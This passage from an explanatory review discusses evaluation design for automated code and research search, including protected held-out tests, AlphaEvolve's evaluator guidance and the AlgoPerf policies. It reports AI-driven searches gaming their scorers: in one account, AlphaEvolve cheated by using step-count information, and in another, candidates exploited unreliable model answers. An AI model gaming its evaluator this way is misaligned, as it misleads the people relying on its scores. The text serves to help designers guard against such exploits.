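Under this proposal, a candidate may influence the steering signal, because nobody treats that signal as proof. The protected test must stay out of the search, or the search will optimise for it. He and colleagues allow the search to receive a general verdict, but not a score or a marking scheme. Even verdicts leak a little information, so their number needs a limit.

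The proposal has the same weakness as any final re-test, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A protected test can stop a bad result from becoming a claim, but it can't fix a poor signal guiding the search, so the search may still waste its whole budget.

The evidence is thin so far. He and colleagues give one worked example, in which an AI agent had to discover the laws of a simulated world. In one run, the agent also saw how badly its current law fitted its data and which conditions it had already explored. It found the hidden law and scored 1.0 for its explanation. Without this information, it scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. This single pair of runs supports only the claim about steering. Both runs had the same protected test, so they can't show that protection reduces false discoveries.

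A separate test also uses up data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept 10% of their labelled data for choosing the final solution, and found that this worked only marginally better than choosing by the score used to guide the search. Schneider and colleagues cite an older study in which setting aside data for the final choice made the results worse, because it left less data for the search. When data are scarce, a protected test may therefore be more useful for reporting an unbiased score than for choosing a better solution.

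AIDE² falls between these extremes. Each research agent sees only a public score for its solutions, while the search uses a private score on held-out data to choose which agent to keep. But the program that rewrites the agents has access to the private scores, so those scores guide the outer search. Srikanth and colleagues therefore needed the outside benchmarks to certify the result. They also warn that one noisy private score can make the search select the wrong agent and misdirect everything that follows.

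### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

Ordinary software teams now have to make these choices. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that any Google Cloud customer can use AlphaEvolve, and that customers run the evaluator on their own machines. A customer who writes a weak evaluator gets programs that exploit it.

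Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a penalty if breaking a rule adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. If breaking a rule adds 10 points and the penalty term is 0.5, the total score rises unless the penalty's weight is at least 20. The guide recommends a much larger weight and, if that fails, a line in the prompt saying that violations are invalid. The line may make violations rarer, but it doesn't change the score of a program that commits one.

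Other pages in the guide disagree about how strict to be. *Quantify the optimization target* says that a wrong program should get a failing score however fast it is. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, so that a program that passes four tests out of five ranks above one that passes none. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* suggests combining them, with a huge flat penalty for code that fails basic checks, a graded penalty for failed tests, and performance measurements only for correct programs. To keep this safe, the designer should ensure that every correct program outranks every incorrect one. For example, correct programs could score from 0 to 100 for speed, and incorrect ones could score minus the number of tests they fail.

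The guide recommends fixing random seeds during the search and testing the winners on held-out data to guard against exploits of the evaluator. The two should be used together because a search can overfit to fixed seeds. The guide also suggests running each program twice on the same input to catch tricks with randomness. This would catch a program whose output varies, but not one with a lucky seed built in, which would give the same answer both times. Finally, the guide suggests being suspicious of any program that finishes in microseconds, because it may be returning a stored answer.

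Most of this advice has no reported cases behind it. The page on reward hacking describes what AlphaEvolve "may" do but gives no incidents or rates. The guide's closest reference to experience is its remark that many real deployments use a measurement that needs few resources to drive the search and one that needs more to confirm the winners, but it doesn't name any of those deployments.

Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve have reported evaluator exploits. Besides the leaky check on positivity, Georgiev and colleagues mention candidates that exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a function to measure progress through a step-by-step procedure in geometry. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve cheated by using information that revealed how many steps had passed, such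 as a count of the objects created so far. Experience therefore supports the guide's warning about evaluator exploits, though the guide doesn't cite it. These accounts don't provide similar support for the advice on penalty weights, fixed seeds and running programs twice.

Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* also suggests pausing a search after about 1,550 evaluations without clear progress, then rewriting the problem description or adjusting the penalties. A user who adjusts the penalties should re-score the stored programs, or the search will compare old and new candidates scored with different penalties.

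### The policies applied

Designers can combine these policies. AlgoPerf fixes the hardware and the maximum time, takes the median of five random seeds, counts self-tuning toward an entrant's time, and lets entrants choose the batch size. The median mattered on an image-recognition task, where four algorithms reached the target at least once but only one did so reliably. Scoring the 18 entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, which is reasonable for a final test but far too much for every step of a search.

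| Condition | Fix | Draw after submission | Charge | Leave free and re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Set one budget in the unit that limits the user, and enforce it from outside the candidate | Draw the budget from the range that users have, if they differ | Subtract a price per unit, or report the score-cost frontier | Re-test a shortlist at the user's budget |
| Episode length | Score every policy over the same number of steps, unless lasting longer is the task | Draw the time limit, so that policies can't save a burst for the end | Charge per step if speed matters, and check that finishing still pays more than giving up | Let agents tune their own discount factor in training, but score them with a fixed one |
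| Seed | Give all candidates in a round the same seeds | Draw test seeds once the code is final | Count every seed a candidate tries as a full run | Keep a lucky seed only if the user needs just the object it produced; otherwise re-test on new seeds |
| Stopping point | Set the number of tests or looks at the data in advance | Draw the checkpoint to score, if users can't choose one themselves | Charge for each extra step or run | Let candidates submit early, but run every test on what they submit |
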